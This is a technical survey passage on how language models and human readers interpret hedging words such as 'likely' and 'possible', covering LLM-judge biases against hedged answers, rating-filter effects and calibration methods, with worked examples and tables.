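In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 phrases expresses, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered ten times per phrase with a whole number from 0 to 100, and was given the phrase without a surrounding sentence. The researchers compared these answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies.

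On average, the models ranked the phrases as people do, and they matched people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people, and the models also disagreed with each other most about this word. The models gave somewhat higher numbers than people for positive phrases such as "likely" and negative ones such as "unlikely". The gap was about 2 points larger for the negative phrases, though that difference could be due to chance.

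The choice of human benchmark affects how far apart models and people seem. If "likely" and "unlikely" were symmetric around 50%, the average probabilities assigned to them would add up to 100%. They add up to about 96% for the models and 85% in Mosteller and Youtz's figures, a difference of 11 points. But in the 1967 survey, the Dutch survey and Kucharski's quiz, they add up to between 90% and 92%, which is 4 to 6 points below the models.

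### Why a consistent model may still disagree

Suppose one model answers 50 for "possible" ten times out of ten, and another answers 35 every time. Neither varies at all, yet they are 15 points apart. If every model gives the same number of answers, the variation in the whole set has two parts:

variance of all answers = average variance within each model + variance of the models' averages

In this example, the first part is 0 and the second is 7.5², or about 56. A developer who tests one judge repeatedly measures only the first part.

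Petridis and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation along with the number made most models' answers vary less but increased the differences between models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, however, varied much more on "possible" when asked to explain, perhaps because their explanations drew on different senses of the word. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes misapplied the scale and once gave "impossible" a 90% chance.

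A model can match the average human reading of a hedge and still misjudge many individual readers. One that always read "possible" as 37% would match the human average exactly, but it would be wrong about the many readers who take the word to mean "barely possible" and the many who put it above 50%.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. They gave a model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a phrase that described it, and then, in a separate query, asked what number the phrase represented. If a model describes 72 as "likely" and later reads "likely" as 75, the error is 3.

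A model that ignores the phrase and always answers 50 has an average error of 25. A model that uses only k different numbers, evenly spaced, has a minimum average error of 25/k, because each number covers a stretch of the scale 100/k wide and the average distance to the middle of that stretch is a quarter of its width. The table compares this minimum with the actual errors of five models.

| Model | Different numbers used | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
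|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models, all small, did worse than they would have by always answering 50. Larger models were usually more consistent than smaller ones from the same developer, so a company that uses a small judge to save money could get labels based on almost arbitrary readings. But a low error doesn't show that a model uses words as people do, because a model that described 40 as "likely" and read "likely" as 40 would have no error.

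### Reading someone else's confidence

A judge has to estimate how sure the writer of an answer is, separately from its own estimate of whether the answer is true. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested this with sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely that it will rain today". They asked 94 people in the United States, and then ten models, how probable the speaker thought the statement was. The sentences combined 14 uncertainty phrases with statements that nobody could check, such as a claim that a stranger's boss has two pets.

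The main score for a reading is the share of people who gave the same number. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average person. People averaged 17.6%, GPT-4 scored 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%, and the highest possible score was 27.6%.

However, the measure favours a reader who always interprets a word the same way. Suppose 40% of people read "likely" as 70%, 30% read it as 75% and 30% as 60%. A model that always answers 70% scores 40%. The people themselves average only 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34%, because their disagreement lowers their score. The models' answers were much less spread out than people's, and GPT-4's stayed that way even when the researchers allowed more randomness in its output. A high score therefore means that a model is close to the most common reading, but it is little evidence that the model could stand in for a varied group of readers.

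The researchers then used true and false statements that most people and models could check, such as "the capital city of Peru is Lima". The speaker's phrase should mean the same whether the statement is true or false. But the six best models gave readings 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, while people showed a much smaller difference. Agreement with the original human readings fell by 0.9 points for people and by an average of 4.3 points for the models.

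The effect was far larger for some phrases than for others. Belem and colleagues report a gap between true and false statements of 49.5 points for "possible" and of about 6 points in most models for "uncertain". When they repeated the test with 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models again gave readings that were significantly lower, by 6 to 17 points, for false statements.

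This could distort calibration measurements that use an LLM judge to turn hedges into numbers. Suppose a chatbot writes "probably" in every answer and 70% of its answers are right. Its hedges don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC should be 0.5. But if the judge knows the facts and reads "probably" as 74% in the right answers and 67% in the wrong ones, the chatbot will seem more confident when it is right, and its measured AUROC will be a perfect 1.

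The same habit would harm preference labels most when the chatbot is more accurate than the judge. If the judge wrongly dates the canal's opening to 1859, it will treat "probably 1869" as wrong and also read the "probably" as weaker than the chatbot intended.

Belem and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral, all from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models, but only on isolated phrases, with no statement to believe or doubt. No published study appears to have repeated Belem and colleagues' test of beliefs on the newer models.

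### Different prompts and languages

A model's reading also depends on how the researcher asks. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put 17 phrases into short narratives and compared the models' numbers with the 123 responses in the University of Illinois survey. In this preprint, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. (One of the researchers wrote in The Conway Daily Sun that the study has since appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*.)

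GPT-4's median was the same as people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but 10 points away for "probable" and "unlikely" and 15 points away for "likely". Belem and colleagues had found GPT-4 much closer to people, with an average error of less than 5 points per phrase. The two studies used different prompts, phrases and groups of people, and an average can hide a large error on one common word. A developer can't assume that a judge's reading of "likely" in a published study will hold with a different prompt.

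Tang and colleagues also tested the GPT models in Chinese, along with ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text. Switching from English to Chinese moved GPT-4's median for "highly likely" by 10 points and its median for "we doubt" by 40. ERNIE-4's median for "we doubt" also differed by 40 points from that of the English-speaking survey respondents. Such a large difference suggests that some models rated the strength of the doubt instead of the probability of the claim, as some human readers seem to have done with "unlikely" and "cannot".

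In another test, GPT-4 had to choose a phrase to fit some data. For example, it was given 20 heights, 12 of them below 99, and had to say whether the next would be "almost certainly", "likely" or "maybe" below 99, or choose one of two phrases for lower probabilities. It did much better than chance, but it often chose the same phrase even when the range was widened and the true probability rose. A judge model that did this might not detect that a chatbot had used "likely" for both a 60% claim and a 90% one.

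### Verdicts on hedged answers

A judge model could interpret hedges perfectly and still penalize answers that contain them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* with a benchmark called EMBER. They took answers that people had marked as right or wrong and had GPT-4o add either a hedge or a strengthener. They used the 20 most common of each kind in chatbot output, and people checked that the results sounded natural. The facts in each answer stayed the same, so the judge's verdict should not have changed.

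In one part of the benchmark, the judge received a question, a reference answer and one of 2,000 chatbot answers, and had to mark the chatbot's answer as correct or incorrect. In the other, it received a correct and an incorrect response to each of 823 instructions and had to pick the correct one. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges can favour whichever response comes first. The table's first two columns of figures cover correct answers that GPT-4 wrote.

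| Judge | Accepted, plain | Accepted, hedged | Correct one picked, no hedges | Only the correct one hedged | Only the wrong one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 48% | 77% | 47% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% | 89% | 72% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 77% | 77% | 58% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 89% | 93% | 86% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 74% | 93% | 88% | 96% |

When GPT-4o judged one answer at a time, a hedge made it reject about a fifth of the correct answers it would otherwise have accepted, even though it was given the reference answer. A judge might treat some of the hedges as declining to answer. For example, one answer in the benchmark begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more correct answers when they contained a hedge.

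In the comparisons, every judge did worse when only the correct response had a hedge and better when only the wrong one did. Strengtheners also usually counted against an answer, but less than hedges. The larger models were generally less affected. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts to make the judges ignore the markers, and some helped, but none eliminated the effect.

Accuracy alone can hide how often a judge changes its verdict. When both responses had hedges, Llama 3 8B changed 22% of its verdicts, but its accuracy rose by only 2 points because the changes nearly cancelled out. The researchers therefore also report how many verdicts switch in either direction.

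Nine people then did the single-answer task on 100 items, with three people for each version. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. A sample this small could miss a difference of a few points, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's. Checking an answer against a key leaves little room for taste, so this result shows only that people can ignore a hedge when judging correctness. They may not ignore it when choosing the answer they prefer.

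The most striking result comes from a contest between two chatbots, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. It preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, that fell to 22.8%. In Bradley–Terry terms, the hedges lowered GPT-4o's score by

ln(0.586/0.414) − ln(0.228/0.772) ≈ 1.57

The human votes that Zhou and colleagues counted correspond to a penalty of at most 0.18. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Lee and colleagues added hedges to answers that didn't need them, while the human data contained whatever hedges the writers chose. But a developer who replaced human raters with this judge could easily increase the penalty on hedging.

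### Newer judges

Nobody appears to have rerun EMBER on the models used as judges in 2025 and 2026. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test. It had seven models score job interview answers on a five-point scale. Each answer had a confident version and a hedged version, which had the same content but added phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". The hedged versions averaged 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28, and all seven models scored the hedged versions lower. Interviewers may reasonably value confidence, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the same models would judge hedging in a factual answer, such as a date.

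The models' explanations often attributed the low scores to something other than hedging. Among the six models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 90% of the assessments of hedged interviews cited a lack of detail, but so did 80% of the assessments of confident interviews. A developer who relied on such explanations to check whether a judge penalised hedging would probably miss the penalty.

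To see why judges disagree, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 models compare about 50,000 pairs of answers. Each model picked the better answer and, in separate queries, said which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, including hedging, clarity and factual accuracy. The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality:

probability of choosing answer A = logistic(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

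Each d records which answer the judge thought had more of a quality, and each w is the weight on that quality. A judge with a negative weight on hedging tends to choose the less hedged answer when the other qualities are equal.

When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 86% of the qualities compared. The weights judges gave these qualities differed much more, with an average correlation of 0.61 between judges, but each judge's weights were almost the same when estimated from different halves of the data. Each judge therefore seems to weight qualities in its own consistent way, so switching to another model could change the penalty on hedging even if both models interpret hedges the same way.

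The 86% agreement needs some caution because it covers only comparisons where each judge made the same choice in both orders, about 22% of the total. With only one order, agreement was about 70%. Two judges can also agree that "it probably opened in 1869" is the more hedged answer while one reads "probably" as 60% and the other as 85%. The study is therefore better evidence about differences in taste than about how much readings of hedges vary.

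Strong judge models are also fairly consistent. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that nine recent models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated a query, added a meaningless string of characters or swapped the order of two arguments. Some of the tasks were to rate how much a political answer hedged. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did worse in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). Its rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0% on some questions to 46% on another.

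### One reading in place of many

The best argument for LLM judges is that developers can measure and adjust them. A few hundred queries would be enough to learn how a judge reads every common hedge. *MetaFaith* (2025), for example, compared several judges and prompts with human ratings of how decisive hedged texts sound, and kept the combination that matched best. Developers can also change a judge's preferences. Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's weights with ones fitted to a dataset's labels, and average agreement with those labels rose from 66% to 72%. Developers could use the same method to set the weight on hedging to zero, which would be much harder to do with a few hundred human raters.

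A language model judge's errors don't average out. If 100 people label a pair, some will read "probably" as more certain than the writer meant and others as less certain. If one model produces all 100 labels and reads the word as less certain, the labels will all be biased in the same direction, and because they agree, the data will look cleaner than human labels. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about rubrics, since a model that applies an ambiguous criterion has to settle on one interpretation.

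Even a judge that matched the average reader exactly would miss the harm caused by disagreement among readers. In the earlier worked example, "probably" had the more accurate average reading, but the plain statement was better for readers once the spread of readings was counted. A judge that used only the averages would choose the hedge, and the developer could not tell from its labels that users disagreed about the word.

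A panel of different models would restore some variety, but there is no reason to expect it to match the variety among users, since models differ because of how their developers trained them. The 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested averaged 14 points above people on "possible", so a panel drawn from them would center on too high a reading, whether or not its members agreed. A developer could instead take the range of readings from a survey of people and use the judge only to find the hedges. That would keep the spread of readings in the reward, but the developer would still need human votes to learn how much people dislike hedged answers.

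## Annotation projects that discard or keep disagreement about hedges

Researchers who want a number for each hedge can ask people instead of a language model, but then they have to decide what to do when people disagree. The simplest option is to average the readings. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to a model's confidence using average readings of 35 expressions from a meta-analysis. Each average comes with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the average is known rather than how much people disagree. Other projects filter the readings before averaging them or try to keep the spread.

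### From 50,000 ratings to 12,762

Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected ratings of sentences like the ones chatbots write for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They gave four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 200 factual questions along with the correct answers. The models wrote sentences at five levels of confidence, from high down to a refusal to answer. One model, asked how old Ken Noda was when he performed at the White House, wrote "Ken Noda was likely 20" for moderate confidence and "It's possible he was 20" for low. The researchers drew 10,000 sentences from the resulting 40,000.

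Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then rated how confident each sentence sounded, from 0 to 100. Each survey had 100 of these sentences and five more that doctoral students had already rated. The researchers rejected a survey if at least three of the worker's ratings for those five sentences were far from the students' average, and about 90% of surveys passed. Every sentence received five ratings, for a total of 50,000.

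The researchers then filtered the ratings again:

1. They identified the workers who had always given refusals a score of 0, as instructed.
2. For each of the five confidence levels, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of those workers' ratings. They kept only ratings, from any worker, that fell within one standard deviation of the mean.
3. They kept sentences with at least three remaining ratings and used the average as the sentence's score.

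This left 12,762 ratings and 1,622 sentences. If everyone's ratings had followed the same bell curve as the careful workers' ratings, about 68% of ratings and 81% of sentences would have remained. Only 26% and 16% did, so the other workers' ratings must have been more scattered or centred on a different value.

About half the moderate-confidence sentences were kept, but only about 3% of the high-confidence ones and 11 of roughly 2,000 refusals. This is odd, since people in the surveys agreed most about phrases close to certainty. The likely reason is that the accepted range is narrowest where the careful workers agreed most. The researchers had selected those workers for rating every refusal 0, which leaves almost no accepted range for refusals.

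### Careless raters and low readers

Some ratings needed to be discarded, such as the scores of 100 that a few workers gave to refusals, the opposite of what the instructions said. But a filter based only on distance from the average removes annotators who always read "I believe" as 30% along with those who click at random.

Suppose five people rate "I believe it opened in 1869" at 30, 35, 70, 75 and 80, and the accepted range is 55 to 85. The filter keeps the three highest ratings, which average 75 with a standard deviation of 5. All five ratings average 58 with a standard deviation of 24. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", but a range of one standard deviation either side of the mean can include both only if the standard deviation is at least 20 points.

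The filter shrinks the spread even when readers don't fall into two camps. Cutting off a bell curve at one standard deviation on each side of the mean reduces its standard deviation by 46%. That cut would make the spread for "might happen" in Kucharski's quiz appear to be about 10 points instead of 17.7.

The filter can also discard ratings that everyone agrees on, because it uses one range for each confidence level rather than one for each phrase. The models wrote both "likely" and "I'm pretty sure" for moderate confidence. If everyone rated "I'm pretty sure" at 90, the filter could still discard those ratings for being too far from the average of the weaker phrases.

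*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested common methods of removing spammers (people who label without reading). With most methods, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without identifying spammers any more accurately. On subjective tasks, spammers were often less random than honest raters. For example, a spammer who leaves every slider at 50 would pass any filter that accepts a range of ratings including 50.

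Honest raters who disagree also tend to be fairly sure of their answers. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had people judge whether a statement followed from a text or a picture and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Raters were less confident on items they disagreed about, but their confidence was still relatively high. Neither study used hedges, but both suggest that a rating far from the average is weak evidence of carelessness.

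Researchers could use the raw ratings to filter workers more fairly, dropping those who rate erratically and keeping those who consistently give low scores. Each worker rated at least 100 sentences, enough to check whether someone who gives "I believe" a low score does so consistently.

The instructions probably narrowed the ratings before any filtering. They gave example scores of 100 for "there's no doubt", 60 for "I believe" and 30 for "it might have been", and warned workers that ratings far from the experts' could lead to rejection. People who saw no such examples gave "we believe" a median of 75% in the Illinois survey and "might happen" an average of 40% in Kucharski's. As with the official guidelines, raters who have seen a scale may no longer interpret the words as users do.

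### A small error against filtered averages

Tao and colleagues used the ratings to train a small language model that converts any sentence into a confidence score. They trained it on sentences that had failed the last step of the filter and tested it on the 1,622 surviving sentences. Its mean squared error was 50.7, or a typical error of about 7 points. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 183 (13.5 points) when asked for a score directly and 278 (16.7 points) when given a prompt from earlier research. The small model scored a full set of test answers in about a second, while GPT-5 took around ten minutes.

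The comparison favours the small model. Every test score is an average of ratings close to the mean for one of five levels, so a program could do well just by identifying which level a sentence came from. GPT-5 hadn't seen the example scores that the workers saw. The earlier prompt also gives refusals the maximum score, whereas the workers had to give them 0. The 11 refusals could contribute 11 × 100² / 1,622, or about 68, to GPT-5's error of 278.

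The converter would also be less accurate for individual readers than its 7-point error suggests. If the filtered averages match the true averages and readings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean squared error for individuals is 50.7 + 15², or about 276, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17 points.

Tao and colleagues used the converter to measure chatbots' calibration. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when uncertain cut its calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20. The same instruction hardly changed GPT-5's error, which went from 0.471 to 0.467. Claude's improvement is large enough that it would probably still appear with a different converter, but the exact figures might change. If the converter scores "I believe" 15 points lower than users do, it will understate by 15 points how overconfident answers with that phrase sound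 to them.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hedge without being told to. They estimated its uncertainty from how much its answers varied across ten attempts at each question, then trained it on sentences that other models had written for that level of confidence. Its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 on one question set and from 0.78 to 0.76 on SimpleQA. They used the human ratings to help measure the result, but not to choose the training sentences.

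### Perfect agreement about categories

Some researchers sort answers into categories instead of using numbers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two coders labelled how certain the answers of five language models sounded. "Hedged" covered phrases such as "I think" and "might", "assertive" covered words such as "definitely", and "qualified" covered everything in between, including "likely" and plain statements. On the 359 answers that both people coded, their agreement was a kappa of 0.498. They then re-read the definitions, coded the same answers again and reached a kappa of 1.0.

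Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is common when one category dominates. Suppose each coder labels 80% of answers qualified, 18% hedged and 2% assertive. Two coders labeling at random in those proportions would agree 67.3% of the time (0.8² + 0.18² + 0.02²). A kappa of 0.498 would then mean that the coders agreed on about 84% of the 359 answers (0.673 + 0.498 × 0.327) and disagreed on about 60.

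The coders resolved every disagreement by re-reading a page of definitions, so they had probably differed over which words belonged in which category. This is encouraging for anyone writing instructions for raters, though the coders didn't test whether they would also agree on new answers.

Two coders could both label "might" as hedged even if one reads it as 20% and the other as 60%, so the labels reveal little about how each coder reads the word. The qualified category also groups "it likely opened in 1869" with "it opened in 1869", which readers take to be much more certain. Because an answer containing "likely" counts as unhedged, this affects the study's main finding on hedging, that 75% of wrong answers carried no hedge.

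Coders can agree closely and still make the same mistake. The same coders had a kappa of 0.853 on whether answers were correct, but they both marked as incorrect all 19 replies in their shared sample that only asked for clarification, although the rules called for a separate label. Sadi and colleagues later corrected 247 labels of this kind.

Agreement is much lower when people place phrases on a finer scale. In *Communication in radiology*, 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors ranked terms by certainty, and kappa was between 0.10 and 0.35.

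### A curve for each phrase

Wang and colleagues keep this disagreement by representing each phrase as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Beta(2, 2) is a hump centred on 0.5. Raising both parameters together narrows the hump, and raising α alone moves it towards 1. To fit a curve to people's answers, they match its mean m and variance v to those of the data:

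α + β = m(1 − m) / v − 1

α = m × (α + β)

For medical phrases, they used a survey in which 142 radiologists chose the phrase they preferred for each of several levels of certainty. Of these radiologists, 4.9% chose "possibly" for a probability of 0–5%, 17.6% for 10–25%, 16.9% for 25–75% and 0.7% for 75–90%. Placing each group at the middle of its range gives a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so by the formulas above the curve is roughly Beta(1.4, 3.2). According to MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports*, most of the curve for "consistent with" lies between 90% and 100%, while "may represent" has a broad hump around 50%.

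The radiologists were choosing words to express a probability, so these curves describe how radiologists write. A patient or another doctor might read the words differently.

A Beta curve can also misrepresent a phrase that has two distinct meanings, as "possible" seems to. If half of readers take a phrase to mean 20% and the other half take it to mean 60%, the mean is 40% and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points. The fitted curve is Beta(2, 3), which peaks at 33%, a value neither group meant.

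### Replacing 30% of "likely" with "maybe"

With a curve for each phrase, Wang and colleagues can count each answer partly towards several levels of confidence when they calculate calibration error. A small example shows the effect. Suppose a chatbot writes "likely" in 200 answers, of which 120 are right, and "maybe" in 30 answers, of which 9 are right. Half of readers take "likely" to mean 60% and half 80%. For "maybe", the two readings are 40% and 60%. Each "likely" then counts half at 60% and half at 80%, which gives three groups:

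- At 80%, the equivalent of 100 answers, 60% of them right, a difference of 0.20
- At 60%, the equivalent of 115 answers, 56% right, a difference of 0.04
- At 40%, the equivalent of 15 answers, 30% right, a difference of 0.10

Weighted by the number of answers, the calibration error is 0.113.

To reduce such errors, Wang and colleagues adjust how often the writer uses each phrase. Their method comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. For every pair of phrases, a program calculates how much the calibration error would change, per use, if the second phrase replaced the first everywhere. It then searches for the set of replacements that most reduces the error, with a penalty for changing the overall mix of phrases. For example, it might replace 30% of uses of "likely" with "maybe".

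The table shows what that would do in the example if the program picked the 30% at random. AUROC measures how well the phrases separate right answers from wrong ones.

| "Likely" replaced with "maybe" | Calibration error, average readings | Calibration error, spread kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.061 | 0.100 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.061 | 0.100 | 0.50 |

The 30% replacement nearly halves the error when the calculation uses average readings. "Maybe" now appears in 90 answers, of which 45 are right, matching its average reading of 50%. But half of readers still take it to mean 40% and half 60%, and most of the improvement disappears when the calculation includes the spread of readings.

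The replacement also makes the phrases less informative, because it changes them for right and wrong answers alike. Replacing every "likely" with "maybe" gives the same calibration error as replacing 30% of them, but leaves a chatbot that always says "maybe". Wang and colleagues warn that changing every "present" to "maybe" in a medical report would make it much less useful, so they penalise large changes in how often each phrase is used.

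Wang and colleagues tested the method on 2,662 chest X-ray reports, each paired with a CT scan report on the same patient from within 12 hours, and treated the more detailed CT report as the truth. Radiologists were generally overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". For edema (fluid in the lungs), the program suggested "may" in place of "present" and "likely", which lowered the calibration error on reports not used for fitting. They haven't tested whether radiologists would follow such advice.

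The results for language models on two question sets depended on how well calibrated the model was to begin with.

| Model | SciQ, before → after | TruthfulQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 → 0.06 | 0.28 → 0.07 |

Standard methods that adjust a numerical score did about as well as the phrase map, whose advantage is that it outputs a word someone can use. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues reduced each curve to its mean, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement would remain with the spread included.

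The curves behind this table came from GPT-4o, which proposed 12 phrases and a distribution for each. Wang and colleagues also tried curves fitted to the Illinois survey of 123 people, and all three models looked worse calibrated on both question sets. GPT-4o's error on SciQ, for example, was 0.20 with the human curves and 0.11 with its own. The two sets of curves also covered different phrases, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a model can be well calibrated by its own definition of "likely" but overconfident by its readers' definition, so a developer who rewards calibration by the model's definition won't necessarily get a model that is calibrated for readers.

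### Agreement as a second number

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* is by Yeh and six other researchers who had also worked on the filtered dataset. They assign a curve to a whole sentence because "I think it's probably 1869" contains two hedges that readers interpret together. The curve's mean, α / (α + β), is the average reading. They call α + β the concentration and treat it as a measure of how strongly readers agree. Applying the fitting formula above to Kucharski's data gives a concentration of about 18 for "likely" and about 7 for "might happen".

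Yeh and colleagues also propose a measure called Faithfulness Divergence, which is meant to show how surprised readers would be to learn the truth. If the claim turns out to be right, α rises by 1, and if it turns out to be wrong, β does. The measure is

(α + β) × KL divergence of the updated curve from the original

A high score means that the wording led readers to expect the wrong outcome. Some values show how it behaves.

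| Average reading | Concentration | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 0.12 | 1.90 |
| 70% | 20 | 0.21 | 1.12 |
| 70% | 5 | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

At the levels found in surveys, agreement among readers has little effect on the score for a wrong claim. Cutting the concentration from 20 to 5 lowers the score by only about a tenth. Yeh and colleagues report a much larger difference, with scores of 2.93 and 0.49 for wrong answers with concentrations of about 26 and 1, but the average readings of those answers also differed (81% and 66%).

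A phrase that divides readers scores slightly better here than one they agree on, because readers as a group held the mistaken belief less firmly. In the earlier worked calculation, disagreement made a hedge worse because more readers ended up far from the truth. Which result is right depends on whether the developer cares about each reader's error or the group's.

The measure also favours understatement. For claims that are right 80% of the time, wording that people read as 80% has an average score of 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 1.90 = 0.48, while wording that people read as 70% has a better (lower) average of 0.39. This is a good reason to follow Yeh and colleagues' advice to use the measure as a diagnostic tool and not to train on it.

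### Finding a hedge to match

Their method for rewriting answers starts with an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. The estimate can come from the answer's wording, from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or from how many of 20 attempts at the question agree. The method corrects the estimate's mean by Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to past results:

log(m′ / (1 − m′)) = w × log(m / (1 − m)) + b

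For example, if w is 0.5 and b is −0.4, a mean of 0.85 becomes 0.61. The concentration stays the same, because right and wrong answers can show what the average reading should be but not how much readers should agree.

A program then searches a list of hedges, each with its own curve. It takes the 30 whose means are closest to the target and narrows them to five by comparing the full curves using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the values in one curve would have to move to match the other. A language model rewrites the answer with those five hedges as a guide.

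Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five models and three question sets. Using agreement between repeated attempts gave the best results. The table shows calibration error averaged over the five models, with the spread of readings included.

| Question set | Original answers | Model told to hedge when uncertain | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.206 | 0.180 | 0.104 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.131 |
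| TruthfulQA | 0.369 | 0.347 | 0.203 |

Calibration error fell by 45% to 59%, far more than from simply asking for hedges. The hedges also became more informative, with AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU and from 0.61 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA. AUROC barely changed when the method used only the answer's wording. Repeated attempts show which answers are doubtful, which neither Platt scaling nor better wording can do.

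Faithfulness Divergence fell by 22% on MMLU and 66% on the other two sets, though the paper's results for individual models imply larger falls of 44% and 74%. But wording that everyone reads as roughly a 50% chance would score about 0.48 whether the answer was right or wrong, and the rewritten TruthfulQA answers averaged 0.47. The fall is therefore weak evidence that readers learn much from the new wording.

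### Whose disagreement the curves record

Language models supplied the ratings behind the list of hedges. For each phrase, one model wrote 20 sentences from templates such as "The neighbour is home", and three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, each rated every sentence three times. The curve for a phrase therefore combines up to 180 scores, and its width reflects differences between models, sentences and repeated ratings, not disagreement between people.

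These models are doubtful substitutes for human readers. In the tests by Petridis and colleagues, Mistral 7B was among the least consistent models, and even larger models tended to give higher numbers than people do. There is also little reason to expect a model to predict where people disagree. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' stated confidence with the spread of five people's ratings of how polite a request was, and found no correlation stronger than 0.14. Confidence in a label isn't the same as a spread of scores, but the result gives no support for inferring disagreement among people from disagreement among models.

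Yeh and colleagues checked the three models' scores against human ratings and found a correlation of 0.85. However, the human ratings were the 1,622 averages left after the earlier filter, and the prompt given to the models included human scores for hedges from the same research. The check shows that the models can put sentences in roughly the right order, but it can't show that the spread of their scores matches the spread of people's ratings, because the filter had already removed most of that spread.

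The same three models also judged the rewritten answers, so the improvements reflect how those models read the new wording. A test with people would need curves based on human ratings of the hedges, and people to judge the rewritten answers. Collecting the ratings is affordable, since the 50,000 ratings that Tao and colleagues bought would have covered about 280 phrases at 180 ratings each.

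## Training a model on what its readers conclude

Band and colleagues based a text's reward on the forecasts its readers make, rather than giving each hedge a number in advance. Someone who takes "probably" to mean 70% makes the same forecast whether or not they like the word, so a dislike of hedging can't lower the reward, but differences in how people read the word still can.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

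Suppose someone reads a paragraph about the Suez Canal and later has to say when it opened. Call the question x and the paragraph z. The reader function, f(x, z), gives the probabilities that this reader assigns to the possible answers after reading the paragraph. If they are 70% sure of 1869 and 30% sure of 1859, f(x, z) is (0.7, 0.3). If y is the right answer, the model receives

reward = log f(x, z)_y

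which is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. Here, that is log 0.7 = −0.36 if 1869 is right and log 0.3 = −1.20 if 1859 is.

Suppose 1869 has a 70% chance of being right, given what the model knows. The table compares the average log reward with the average of a simpler reward, the probability itself.

| Reader's probability for 1869 | Average log reward | Average of the probability itself |
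|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | −0.632 | 0.54 |
| 70% | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 80% | −0.639 | 0.62 |
| 90% | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 99% | −1.389 | 0.70 |

The average log reward is highest when the reader believes the chance is 70%, while the simpler reward keeps rising as the text sounds more certain. In general, if the true chance is p and the reader believes it is c, the average log reward is p log c + (1 − p) log(1 − c). Its slope with respect to c, p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero only when c = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the true probability gives the best average score.

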